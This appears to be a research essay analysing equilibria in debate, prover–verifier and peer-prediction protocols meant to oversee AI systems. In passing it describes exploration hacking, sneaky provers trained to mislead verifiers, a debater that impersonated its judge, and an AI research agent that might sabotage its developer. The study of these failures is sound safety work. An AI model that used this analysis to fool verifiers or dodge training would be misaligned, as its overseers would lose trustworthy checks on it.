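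An equilibrium may also be only local, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in a limited set, such as those close to its current one. Babbling can then reappear. Suppose the prover fills in Sudoku grids at random, and no small change to its weights would make it produce valid solutions. If the verifier started checking the grids, the prover couldn't respond with a valid one, so checking wouldn't help the verifier recognise solvable puzzles. Both could keep their current strategies, even though a verifier that committed to checking would do very well against a prover free to choose any strategy.

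### Ties and unprovable claims

Basing losses on the worst case creates ties among the prover's best responses. Suppose one true claim is so hard to prove that the verifier accepts its proof only 60% of the time. The prover's loss depends only on the true claim accepted least often, so its loss doesn't increase if it writes its other proofs so poorly that they are also accepted only 60% of the time. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition has the verifier prepare for the tied response that is worst for it, but this doesn't help because the verifier's own loss also depends only on the worst case. The theorem still holds, but the verifier may be much less accurate on ordinary claims than it could be.

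Theorem 8 doesn't apply if the verifier's abilities don't allow any valid protocol. By definition, the completeness and soundness errors then add up to at least 1 whatever the verifier does. A verifier that rejects everything has a completeness error of 1 and a soundness error of 0, so no other verifier has a lower loss. Ignoring the prover is therefore an equilibrium strategy even when the verifier moves first.

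One pair of claims is enough to cause this. Suppose a set of questions contains a million Sudoku puzzles and a claim about how a hidden coin landed. Whatever the prover sends, the verifier can't tell a true claim about the coin from a false one. The coin alone makes its worst-case loss at least 1, so checking the Sudoku solutions can't do better than rejecting everything. Checking them would still lower its average loss. Designers who use worst-case losses therefore have to exclude questions the verifier can't settle, which requires knowing which ones they are.

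### Why a prover can safely lead in prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a guarantee in which the prover leads. The protocol targets obfuscated arguments like those Barnes and colleagues found, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which.

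In prover–estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the error. It only estimates probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator puts on the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for these. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains if it named the direction of the error correctly and loses if it didn't.
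3. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the last estimate was from that judgement.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. Its stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each stage, where ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims.

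Suppose a claim is true because two subclaims are both true, ρ is 2, and a human can judge each subclaim. The initial reward is at most 1/4, the stakes for the breakdown are 1/2, and those for the human judgement are 1. The prover correctly answers "yes". The estimator assigns this answer a probability of 60%, so the prover earns 0.15 on average. The prover then marks 60% as too low. To stay consistent with 60%, the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of 80% and rules out both being false. The prover picks a subclaim and marks 80% as too low. The human finds the subclaim true, and the prover earns another 0.2. The prover's total is 0.35, compared with 0.25 if the estimator had honestly assigned 100% throughout, so the estimator loses 0.1 by doubting a true claim.

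Obfuscation does not increase the prover's expected reward. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator assigns each a 90% probability of being true. A prover that picks one and challenges that estimate as too low gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so its average gain is zero.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × e chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an e chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Suppose an argument claims that most studies find a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. If each study had a 25% chance of being wrong, the errors could be correlated so that they always overturned the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs 100 separate steps to be correct, ρ is 100, because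 if each step had a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors could be correlated so that exactly one step was always wrong. The 2025 preprint of the protocol defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects both.

In a game with d rounds of subclaims, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim. If a prover answers a share s of questions correctly, some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can limit that prover's average earnings to about s/ρ^(d+1).

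This is why leading doesn't make the prover silent. If the prover answers "yes" to every question and never disputes an estimate, the estimator can put zero probability on "yes", and the prover gets no reward. Silence benefited the prover in the binary erasure channel because it had to argue for "yes" even when the answer was "no". Here the prover chooses its own answer, so it can be honest on every question.

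The order of commitment also matters less in a zero-sum game. The prover's Nash equilibrium strategy would also be optimal if it committed first, so an equilibrium of simultaneous play can't leave it worse off than leading would. In prover–verifier games, coordination failures can.

The guarantee's proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one in practice. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent, using the correct answers at each step, so nobody could run the procedure on questions that are too hard to check. The bound on the estimator's size also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. If every breakdown the prover can find is unstable, an honest prover may lose, because the protocol can't distinguish the honest argument from an obfuscated one.

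### What a safety argument needs

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They plan to train the agent with prover–estimator debate. Their argument requires that:

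- training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game;
- in any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes on only a small share of questions;
- continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use;
- the remaining mistakes are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

To show that training has reached a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues would first look for signs that further training brings little improvement, but this would suggest only a local equilibrium. They acknowledge that they lack good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local equilibrium that isn't global.

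The claim about mistakes covers every approximate global equilibrium, so a single uninformative one would defeat it. Suppose a game has one equilibrium with a 1% error rate and another in which the judge ignores the debaters and is wrong 30% of the time. Proving that training had reached a global equilibrium would then guarantee only that the error rate was no higher than 30%. The developer could try to show that training never reaches the bad equilibrium, but this claim about the training process would need its own evidence.

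Theorem 8 couldn't support the claim about mistakes, because its approximate equilibria include the prover that sends a valid solution 1% of the time. The theorem for prover–estimator debate is much stronger but requires more precision. For ρ = 4 and three rounds of subclaims, it can guarantee that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions in every approximate equilibrium in which the prover leads. To get this guarantee, each player must be within about 0.00004 of its best possible payoff, and stability must fail on at most about 0.004% of questions. Rewards that level off are weak evidence of such precision.

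Buhl and colleagues expect the main obstacle to a global equilibrium to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards so that training doesn't reinforce them. They call this expectation mostly a hunch. They want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking.

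Checking whether rewards have leveled off and whether further training of either debater changes anything wouldn't reveal babbling in a debate with a learned judge. No message would earn more than any other, so both checks would give the same results as in a good equilibrium.

In the sketch, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement, and the case depends on evidence that the simulation is accurate. The theorem for prover–estimator debate likewise treats human judgement as fixed. If developers trained the simulated judge on the debates to make its verdicts more accurate, the judge would become a third player, and the theorem would no longer apply.

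## Which rewards make silence pay, and which make it costly?

In the binary erasure channel, a prover that committed first chose silence because of the shape of its reward. With a different reward, the same prover facing the same judge would disclose everything.

### The average posterior cannot move

Suppose a prover always wants its claim accepted, and the claim is true with probability p. The prover commits to a rule for choosing messages before it learns whether the claim is true. The judge learns this rule and is calibrated, meaning that claims it rates as 80% likely are true 80% of the time. After each message m, it therefore states the posterior probability q(m) that the claim is true.

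The prover can make the posterior vary from message to message, but it can't change the average. By Bayes' rule,

P(m) × q(m) = p × P(m | true),

where P(m) is the overall chance that the prover sends m. The chances P(m | true) add up to 1, so summing both sides over all messages gives an average posterior of p. If some messages make the judge more confident in the claim, others must make it less confident.

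Let R(q) be the prover's reward when the judge's posterior is q. A silent prover, whose messages are unrelated to the truth, leaves the posterior at the prior p and earns R(p). A prover that discloses everything moves the posterior to 1 when the claim is true and to 0 when it is false, so it earns p × R(1) + (1 − p) × R(0) on average.

Whether silence or disclosure is better for the prover depends on the shape of its reward R as a function of the judge's posterior q. If R is concave (its graph bends downwards), the prover gains less from a rise in q than it loses from an equal fall. By Jensen's inequality, the average of R(q) is then at most R(p), where p is the prior, so no strategy beats silence. If R is convex (its graph bends upwards), no strategy beats full disclosure. If R is linear, every strategy earns the same average reward.

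Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the general theory in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their sender chooses how its messages depend on the truth, and the receiver sees that choice. They point out that this rules out babbling as a coordination failure, because the receiver already knows what each message means. A prover that commits first in this way is silent only if it can't do better by informing the judge.

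The table applies the rule to a claim that is true with probability 0.3.

| Prover's reward | Silence earns | Full disclosure earns | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ q | −1.74 | −∞ | Silence |
| −(1 − q)² | −0.49 | −0.70 | Silence |
| q | 0.30 | 0.30 | All earn the same |
| 1 if q is at least 1/2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Partial disclosure, which earns 0.60 |
| q² | 0.09 | 0.30 | Full disclosure |

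With the log reward, even a little disclosure hurts the prover. Suppose the prover uses two messages equally often, one that raises the posterior to 0.5 and one that lowers it to 0.1. The prover's average loss falls from 1.74 bits to 1.39 on true claims but rises from 1.74 to 2.49 on false ones. Since 70% of claims are false, its overall loss rises to 2.16 bits.

Silence can be the prover's best strategy even without the log reward's infinite penalty for certain rejection. The reward −(1 − q)² never falls below −1, and silence is still best. Anil and colleagues suggest that designers could replace the log-loss with other convex losses. But a convex loss is a concave reward, so any strictly convex replacement would give a prover that moves first the same reason to stay silent.

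When the reward is q itself, the judge's learning makes no difference to the prover, so any small additional incentive can decide the outcome. For example, a slight penalty for long messages would favour silence.

The squared reward has the opposite effect from the log reward. The average of q² is p² plus the variance of q, so the prover earns more the further its messages move the judge's beliefs.

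All of this depends on the prover accounting for how the judge adapts. If the prover treats the judge's rule as fixed, it sends the message with the highest q whether the reward is log q, q or q², since all three rank messages in the same order. If the judge ignores every message, such a prover has no reason to inform it, even under the squared reward.

The average posterior can also move when the judge is frozen, because a debater can learn to raise the judge's confidence in a claim whether or not it is true. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did this by impersonating the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared three rewards using a frozen judge: the judge's confidence in the debater's side, the logarithm of that confidence, and its log-odds. Debaters trained on plain confidence won 59% of debates against those trained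 on the logarithm and 58% against those trained on the log-odds. Because the judge didn't adapt, this comparison doesn't test whether the log reward encourages silence.

### How to win 60% of cases when 30% of claims are true

A yes-or-no verdict gives the prover a reward that is neither concave nor convex. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly.

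Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It returns "guilty" in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. A 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, assuming the judge sides with the prosecutor when indifferent.

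No prosecutor could do better against a rational judge. At least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30% of defendants are guilty, so the judge can convict at most 60% of them.

The judge is right in all of the 40% of cases that end in acquittal and in half of the 60% that end in conviction. Its accuracy is therefore 70%, the same as if it acquitted everyone. The prosecutor isn't babbling, because the investigation provides real information, but the prosecutor chooses the investigation so that the judge gains nothing from it.

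Such verdicts could still be useful for training, because the judge accepts true claims more often than false ones.

The prosecutor's strategy is also precarious. If the investigation returned "guilty" for 44% of innocent defendants instead of about 43%, the probability of guilt after that result would fall to 49%, and the judge would acquit everyone. A prosecutor who wasn't sure of the judge's threshold might choose 40% instead. The judge would then convict 58% of defendants and be right 72% of the time, slightly more often than without the investigation.

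Kamenica and Gentzkow give a graphical method for rewards with mixed curvature. The method uses straight lines that join any two points on a graph of the reward against the posterior. The prover can earn such a line's height at the prior by using two messages that lead to the posteriors at the line's ends. In the prosecutor's case, the highest line at the prior of 0.3 runs from a reward of 0 at q = 0 to a reward of 1 at q = 0.5, and its height at the prior is 0.6.

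Commitment is essential here. A prosecutor free to report anything would report "guilty" every time, and the judge would ignore the report. But the prosecutor only needs to commit to an investigation, not to reporting its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same if the sender sees the result privately and can hide it but not fake it, as long as the receiver knows which investigation took place. A coding model would be in this position if the judge could see which tests it ran and the model could withhold the results but not alter them.

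### Persuasion about many questions at once

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the prosecutor's problem to many questions. An AI system sees a string of bits and commits to what it will tell a human about them. The human then guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess, while the AI system scores a point whenever the human guesses 1, right or wrong.

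If the bits are independent, the AI system can use the prosecutor's strategy on each one separately. The human then scores no more on average than they would without any messages.

If the bits are related, what the AI system reveals about one bit may also reveal another. The AI system may then get fewer guesses of 1 than it would with independent bits, and the human can benefit. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human's expected number of errors falls by at most half, even if the AI system chooses whichever of its best strategies helps the human most.

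The proof uses a simple strategy that is always available to the AI system. The system draws a second string at random from the same distribution and shows the human both strings, without revealing which is real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the real bit is at least as likely to be 1 as 0, so the human guesses 1. The AI system's best strategy must score at least as many points as this one. That limits how well the human can do, because the AI system gets its extra points when the human guesses 1 but the real bit is 0.

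When the human's unaided guesses are no better than chance, halving the errors would raise the score by 50%. Yachbes and Tardos don't show that this limit can be reached, but they give a six-bit example in which the score rises by about 26%.

### Two debaters who both prefer silence

Suppose two debaters disagree about a claim, and a calibrated judge gives probability q to one side and 1 − q to the other. The first debater earns log q and the second earns log(1 − q). Both functions are concave in q, so both debaters' expected rewards fall when the judge learns something.

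If the judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the claim is true and both debaters stay silent, the one arguing "true" loses 1.74 bits and its opponent loses 0.51. If the debate moves that probability to 0.5 or 0.1 equally often, their average losses rise to 2.16 and 0.58 bits. The debaters want opposite verdicts, but both do better on average when the judge's probability stays at 0.3. Mutual silence is an equilibrium if both commit to their strategies before they know the truth.

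Squared rewards reverse this. If one debater receives q² and the other (1 − q)², full disclosure raises their average rewards from 0.09 to 0.30 and from 0.49 to 0.70. But these rewards encourage debaters to make the judge certain, and its certainty matches the truth only if it is calibrated. If the judge is overconfident, both debaters could gain from arguments that make it certain of a wrong answer about as often as a right one.

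Neither pair of rewards is zero-sum. Rewarding one debater with q and the other with 1 − q would make the game zero-sum, but both debaters would then be indifferent to what the judge learned. Rewarding only the winner of a yes-or-no verdict is also zero-sum, and it leads to a much better result if the debaters can commit.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies rival senders who each commit to their own investigation. When there are only two possible states of the world, every equilibrium fully reveals the true one, unless the senders don't care what the receiver learns.

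The prosecutor example shows why. If neither side investigates, the judge always acquits, so the prosecutor gains by investigating. If the prosecutor runs the investigation that wins 60% of cases, a defence lawyer gains by running one that reveals the truth and cuts the prosecutor's wins to 30%. Either side can reveal everything, which guarantees the prosecutor at least 30% of cases and the defence at least 70%. These shares add up to 100%, so neither side can win more in equilibrium.

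This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that unchecked debate can't improve the verdict, because that proof assumes debaters can make the same statements whichever answer is right. Ravindran and Cui's senders choose their investigations before they know the results, which they can't fake, so the statements they can make depend on which answer is right.

### Paying the prover when the judge is right

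The rewards so far depend only on what the judge believes. If trainers know the correct answers, they can instead pay the prover the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer. When the posterior is q, the claim is true with probability q, so the prover's expected reward is

q × log q + (1 − q) × log(1 − q).

This function is convex, even though log q is concave. At a prior of 0.3, the prover now loses 0.88 bits if it stays silent and nothing if it discloses everything, so a prover that leads will choose full disclosure.

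However, this reward gives the prover the same objective as the judge. A judge trained only with such a prover gets no messages optimized to mislead it, so it may learn to accept messages that a dishonest prover could easily imitate.

### Helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner and colleagues also use correct answers, but they expose the verifier to deception by assigning the prover a helpful or sneaky role with equal probability. A solution matches the helpful role if its final answer is correct and the sneaky role if that answer is wrong.

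Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let a be 1 if the solution matches the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, a) must satisfy two conditions:

- Role condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂.
- Score condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

The prover therefore puts matching its role ahead of being convincing. The verifier minimises its average loss over both roles, which is zero only if the verifier gives 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every incorrect one.

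By Theorem 1, when the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and scores 1, and every incorrect solution scores 0. The theorem assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, that the prover can choose its solution to each problem separately, and that some verifier can achieve zero loss.

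Like the proof for Anil and colleagues' game, this one starts from the fact that a verifier that leads has zero loss in equilibrium. By the role condition, if the helpful prover ever gave a wrong answer, it would gain by giving a correct one instead. Its solutions are therefore all correct, and because the verifier has zero loss, they all score 1.

For the same reason, the sneaky prover's solutions are all wrong, so they all score 0. By the score condition, the prover would switch to any wrong solution that scored higher, so every wrong solution must score 0.

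The curvature of the reward does not affect this argument because the prover moves second. The prover only needs to rank the available solutions, and a concave reward can produce the same ranking as a convex one.

The curvature of r(v, 1) would matter again if the prover were the leader. Half the solutions are correct when the prover plays both roles as assigned, so a calibrated verifier gives an average score of 1/2. If r(v, 1) = v, the prover's average reward over the two roles is 1/2 whether the verifier catches every error or none. If r(v, 1) is strictly concave, the prover does best when the verifier can't tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

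### Three rewards used in training

Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. In their experiments, the verifier's score V could be any number instead of a probability.

Signed relative convincingness compares a group of solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. V′ is a solution's score minus the group's average. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that matches the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either case.

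Correctness-gated convincingness is simpler. The reward is V if the solution matches the role and −2 if it doesn't.

"Iterative Goodharting" uses no roles, and its only reward is V. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The table shows what each reward would pay for four made-up solutions from a helpful prover. Their average score is 0.5.

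| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness | Iterative Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Correctness-gated convincingness meets both conditions as long as no solution scores −2 or less. Signed relative convincingness meets them only among solutions with above-average scores. In the table, the correct solution with a score of 0 gets a lower reward than the wrong solution with a score of 1, which violates the role condition. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this reward to give more weight to being convincing, and found that it worked better in training than the reward that fits the theorem.

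Iterative Goodharting gives a wrong solution the same reward as a correct one with the same score. This violates the role condition entirely, so the theorem's guarantee fails. Suppose the verifier gives every solution a score of 1. The prover then gets the same reward whatever it writes, and it may happen to answer every problem correctly. In that case the verifier has zero loss, even though it would accept any wrong solution. A sneaky prover prevents this by always submitting wrong solutions.

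### Why the reward alone doesn't exclude babbling

Theorem 1 holds only if the verifier commits first. If both players choose at the same time, a reward can satisfy both conditions and still permit an equilibrium in which the verifier learns nothing.

Suppose each problem gives a prime and a composite number, and the task is to pick the composite one. The verifier can multiply but can't find factors. Given 8,051 and 8,053, a helpful prover could answer 8,051 and show that it equals 83 × 97, which the verifier can check. A sneaky prover has no such proof for 8,053, because 8,053 is prime.

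There is a Nash equilibrium in which the prover gives bare answers in both roles and the verifier scores every solution 1/2. Half of the solutions are correct and the verifier can't distinguish them from the others, so scoring each one 1/2 minimizes its expected log-loss. The prover receives r(1/2, 1) for any solution that matches its role, with or without factors, so it can't gain by changing its solutions.

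The helpful prover's answers are all correct in this equilibrium, because the role condition rewards correct answers even when the verifier is indifferent. But the verifier wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust an answer to a new problem. With Iterative Goodharting, the prover would have no incentive to answer correctly either.

A verifier that committed first would avoid this by accepting only solutions with valid factors, because the helpful prover would then supply them. Even when the players move simultaneously, babbling persists only if the verifier would ignore a valid proof, as in the binary erasure channel.

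The equilibrium also depends on the verifier being unable to solve the problems itself. If it could sometimes find the factors unaided, it would do better than scoring everything 1/2. Its scores would then be informative, although the prover's explanations might still add nothing.

### Separating solving from explaining

A prover that has to be both right and easy to check may lose some accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this the legibility tax, and suggest having one model find the answer and another rewrite its reasoning so that it can be checked. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this suggestion into a game between the second model, called the translator, and a verifier. The first model, the solver, is already trained, so it takes no part in the game.

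The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky role. In both, its reward r(v, a) satisfies the same role and score conditions as before, but matching the role is defined differently. A faithful translation matches if it keeps the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translation matches if its answer is wrong. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

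This change also requires a weaker definition of completeness. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, which no real solver does. In the decoupled game, the verifier must give the faithful translation a score of 1 whenever its answer is correct, so a solver that is right only 57% of the time, like the one in the paper's experiments, can still be part of a complete and sound protocol.

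Theorem 1 states that the verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the protocol is complete and sound. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer, so both roles try to fool the verifier, but soundness means that neither succeeds. In these equilibria, users would see a score of 1 for the solver's correct answers and 0 for its mistakes.

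The proof needs a verifier with zero loss and uses a perfect classifier. The theorem doesn't require a verifier that strong, and a perfect classifier would make the translator pointless because it can judge answers without the translator's help. In the problem about primes, a verifier that accepts only valid factors is enough. It has zero loss when the translator responds as well as it can, even though it couldn't judge an answer without the translator.

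Separating the two tasks doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium in simultaneous play. Suppose the solver is right 57% of the time, and the translator gives bare answers in both roles. Half of the translations are sneaky and therefore wrong, so 28.5% of all translations are correct. A verifier that can't tell which ones are correct does best by scoring them all 0.285, so the translator has no reason to explain anything.

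The reward used in training also differs from the one in the theorem. For each problem, the translator writes four versions in the same role, and v′ measures how far the verifier's score for each one is above or below their average. In the faithful role, the rewards are:

- −2 if the translation changes the solver's answer;
- −2 if it keeps the answer but its score is average or below;
- v′ if it keeps a correct answer and its score is above average;
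- −v′ if it keeps a wrong answer and its score is above average.

When the solver is right, this encourages convincing explanations, but because the penalties are equal, an unconvincing faithful translation gets no more reward than an unfaithful one. When the solver is wrong, the highest reward oddly goes to a translation that is only just more convincing than average, whereas the theorem's reward would favour the most convincing one. Unlike the theorem's reward, the training reward for the faithful role also depends on whether the solver is right, so every role in training needs problems with known answers.

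## What if there are no correct answers to train the judge on?

Training a learned judge on correct answers discourages it from ignoring the messages. The theorem about verifiers that commit first, for example, rules out babbling because a verifier that ignores the prover gets some questions wrong and is penalized for each mistake. Trainers can impose that penalty only if they know which verdicts are wrong, and researchers hope debate will work on questions where trainers don't know.

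Without correct answers, researchers could reward the judge for agreeing with other judges, for giving the same verdict when asked again, or for being confident. But a judge that says "yes" to everything with complete confidence can get the maximum reward on all three.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Some developers already train language models on agreement, by having the model answer each question many times and rewarding the attempts that match the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that this drives the model towards always giving the answer it was most likely to give at the start. A model that gets a question right in 50% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 30% would learn to give the right answer every time, but if those percentages were reversed, it would learn to give the wrong one every time.

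A model can also learn to give the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this happening to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, during training on science questions. After 846 steps, the model correctly worked out that one problem needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and that the answer to another was τ₀/k, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It earned the maximum reward because all its attempts agreed. The final answers were as uninformative as babbling, even though the reasoning before them was still informative.

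Training on agreement does not always fail, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes cases where it improves accuracy at first and then collapses. One safeguard in the survey intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the voting errors in a batch of questions have something in common. Unrelated errors can partly cancel out, whereas a shared error pushes the model in one direction.

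### Why "always say yes" can pay more than honesty

Peer prediction is the study of how to pay people for reports that nobody can check, by comparing each report with other people's. Researchers developed it for tasks such as labelling images and grading classmates' essays.

The simplest scheme is output agreement. Two judges assess the same claim, and each earns 1 if their verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Honesty is an equilibrium if each judge, whatever it concludes, believes the other probably concluded the same. Suppose half of all claims are true and each judge is right about 89% of the time, with independent errors. Honest verdicts then match 80% of the time, so each judge earns 0.8 on average.

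If both judges always say "yes", they earn 1. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that any such agreement to submit the same report earns the maximum payment. The judges would earn less by becoming honest, even if both switched together, whereas players stuck in a babbling equilibrium in the cheap-talk examples would often have been better off communicating.

Honesty may not even be an equilibrium when most claims are true. Suppose 90% are true and each judge is right 80% of the time. If one judge concludes that a claim is false, there is still about a 62% chance that the other will call it true, so the first judge does better by saying "true" as well.

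### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the advantage of constant answers by using several questions. Each judge gains a point if its verdict matches the other judge's on a shared question. It loses a point if its verdict on a second question matches the other judge's verdict on a third. The judges don't know which questions serve which purpose.

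If honest verdicts match 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, honest judges score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Judges that always say "yes" match every time in both comparisons and score 1 − 1 = 0. The table compares these strategies with three others, assuming half of the arguments are long.

| What both judges do | Match on the same question | Match across questions | Output agreement pays | Multi-task scheme pays |
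|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Flip separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they believe | 80% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Say "yes" if the argument is long | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

When the judges' errors are independent and equally common on true and false claims, the average payment is

2p(1 − p) × (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1),

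where p is the share of claims that are true and a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies. If the second judge is right more than half of the time, the first earns more by being more accurate. The second judge's verdicts act as a noisy substitute for labels.

If the second judge always says "yes", however, the first gets zero reward whatever it does, so babbling is still an equilibrium. The scheme only makes babbling less rewarding than honesty, which helps if the judges tend to reach the equilibrium with the highest reward for them.

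Reversed verdicts receive exactly the same reward as honest ones because the two minus signs in the formula cancel. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, in a large class of schemes, honesty can't be rewarded strictly more than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way. A few known answers would be enough to tell whether the judges' verdicts are reversed.

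A few trusted judges can also remove the babbling equilibrium. If a judge's partner might be trusted, an honest verdict earns a positive reward on average even when everyone else says "yes", while a constant verdict still earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh conclude that honesty is then "essentially the only equilibrium". An equilibrium with reversed verdicts could still exist if trusted judges were rare, because most partners would be reversing theirs too.

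### More than two possible verdicts

The original scheme can reward dishonesty when some verdicts are similar. Suppose two graders rate essays as poor, fair or good. Both say "good" 50% of the time, both say "poor" 20% of the time and both say "fair" 10% of the time. In the remaining 20%, one says "poor" and the other says "fair". Honest grades match 80% of the time on the same essay and 38% of the time on different essays, so the reward is the difference, 0.42. If both graders say "poor" whenever they think an essay is poor or fair, the match rates become 100% and 50%, and the reward rises to 0.5.

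Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, fix this by changing what counts as a match. For each pair of verdicts i and j, they calculate

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j),

where P(i, j) is the chance that honest judges give i and j on the same question. Two verdicts match if Δᵢⱼ is positive, meaning that they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Poor" and "fair" now match, so honest graders also earn 0.5 and gain nothing by merging the two grades.

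Constant verdicts still score zero because every row and column of Δ sums to zero. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies scores higher than honesty, and that honesty scores strictly higher than any strategy that ignores the question. The correction is often needed in practice. In the 325,523 peer assessments they examined from online courses, covering 104 grading questions, the original scheme's condition held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

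### What peer prediction assumes

These guarantees require questions that look alike in advance, so that judges can't adopt a different rule for each one. They also require that the payment be the judges' only incentive. Shnayder and colleagues exclude, for example, a restaurant reviewer who wants to send the restaurant more customers. A prover rewarded for having its answer accepted has the same kind of outside incentive. Peer prediction therefore suits the judges in a debate better than the debaters.

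A harder problem is that judges may all notice something other than the truth and report that instead. In the last row of the table, they report whether the argument is long, regardless of the truth, and earn 0.5, compared with 0.3 for honesty. Copies of one model could easily fall into this pattern, since they notice the same features and a single update to their shared weights changes them all.

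Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. Any scheme that uses only the judges' reports, and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports relate to each other, sometimes pays more for coordinating on an irrelevant feature than for honesty. This happens because the designer can't specify which of the shared features the judges should report.

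Their remedy is to compare some verdicts with a trusted assessment and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Adding peer prediction to these checks can weaken the incentive to judge honestly. Suppose trainers check 10% of verdicts, pay 1 for each correct one and use the multi-task scheme for the other 90%. Honest judges earn about 0.36 on average, while judges that report length earn 0.5. Trainers would have to check about a third of verdicts before honest judges earned more. If trainers paid nothing for unchecked verdicts, honest judges would earn 0.089 and judges that report length 0.05. Honest judging would then be the better strategy however few verdicts trainers checked, as long as it took no extra effort.

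Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as too wasteful for large crowdsourcing projects. Gao and colleagues later showed that peer prediction may not reduce the number of checks needed, although they didn't show that checks are cheap.

### Peer prediction with language models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply a multi-task scheme to several models that judge another model's answers. For each pair of judges, they split the questions into two groups and count the verdicts in each group in a two-by-two table. The determinant of a table is

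(both "yes") × (both "no") − (only the first "yes") × (only the second "yes").

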